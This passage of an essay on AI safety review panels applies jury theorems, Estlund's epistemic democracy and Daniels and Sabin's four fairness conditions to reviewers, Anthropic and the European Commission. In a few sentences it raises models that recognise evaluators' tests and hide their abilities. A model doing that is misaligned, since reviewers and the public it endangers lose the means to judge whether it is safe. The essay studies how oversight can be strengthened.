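| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |

Three reviewers who gather their own evidence do better than any number who rely on the developer's. Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence of safety when the reviewers all rely on the same evidence. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before review, and five independent reviewers all call it safe, that chance rises to about 99 per cent. If the five share the developer's evidence, it rises only to about 75 per cent, no matter how many more reviewers agree on the same basis.

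To benefit from having several members, a panel should give them access to the model as well as to the developer's report. METR's May 2026 review was more valuable because it used METR's own tests. Separate tests can still share a weakness, since a model that recognises one evaluator's test may recognise them all, and evaluators trained in the same methods may overlook the same danger.

In those circumstances, adding reviewers can make a correct decision less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who are usually right may be usually wrong about one type of case, such as one in which lying witnesses seem honest. Models that hide their abilities could be another. If each of five reviewers had a 40 per cent chance of judging these models correctly, and they erred independently, a majority would be right only 32 per cent of the time.

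Estlund bases his theory on what people learn by giving one another reasons. He does not rely on the jury theorem, partly because it assumes only two options, while political choices often begin with many more. A dissenter can also reasonably doubt that voters are as reliable as the theorem requires. On a safety panel, reviewers should therefore exchange defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) as well as votes, even though discussion may make their mistakes less independent.

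### Four conditions from health care

These theories do not provide a checklist for a particular decision. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed one in the 1990s for American health insurers. Like AI developers, these were often private companies making decisions that could cost lives, in their case by refusing to pay for treatments. Patients and insurers could not agree on principles for making these decisions, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that fair-minded people could accept anyway. They set four conditions:

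- **Publicity:** the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the problem.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

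The table applies them to a release that Anthropic decides on alone and to a European Commission decision on whether to act against a model.

| Condition | Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Largely met: it publishes its risk reports, with some passages removed | Partly met: the developer receives reasons, but the public sees at most a summary of the Model Report |
| Relevance | Met for evidence of safety, but disputed for reasons such as what competitors are doing | Largely met: the law directs the Commission to systemic risk and the developer's duties |
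| Appeal | Weak: outsiders can object, but the company does not have to answer | Met for the developer, but not for most outsiders |
| Enforcement | Weak: the company can change its own policy, though California can penalise it for breaking its published framework | Largely met: EU courts can annul the Commission's decisions |

The relevance condition is especially hard for developers to meet. An insurer that refuses an expensive treatment can say that the money will pay for other members' care. When an AI company cites its need for revenue, the benefit goes first to its investors, while much of the risk falls on strangers. The company might argue instead that its rivals will create the danger anyway. People exposed to the risk could accept this reason as relevant if the company's decision to proceed made them safer, but they would find it harder to accept if every developer used the same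 excuse and the total risk kept growing.

A developer could do much better on publicity and appeal without any new law. Enforcement is harder for it to provide on its own, because a company that can rewrite its promises can also withdraw the right of appeal. The Commission, by contrast, already answers to courts but gives most outsiders no way to appeal.

Daniels and Sabin's conditions omit competence, which Estlund's theory requires. A regulator could publish its reasons, consider only relevant ones, hear every appeal and obey the courts, yet be bad at recognising dangerous models.
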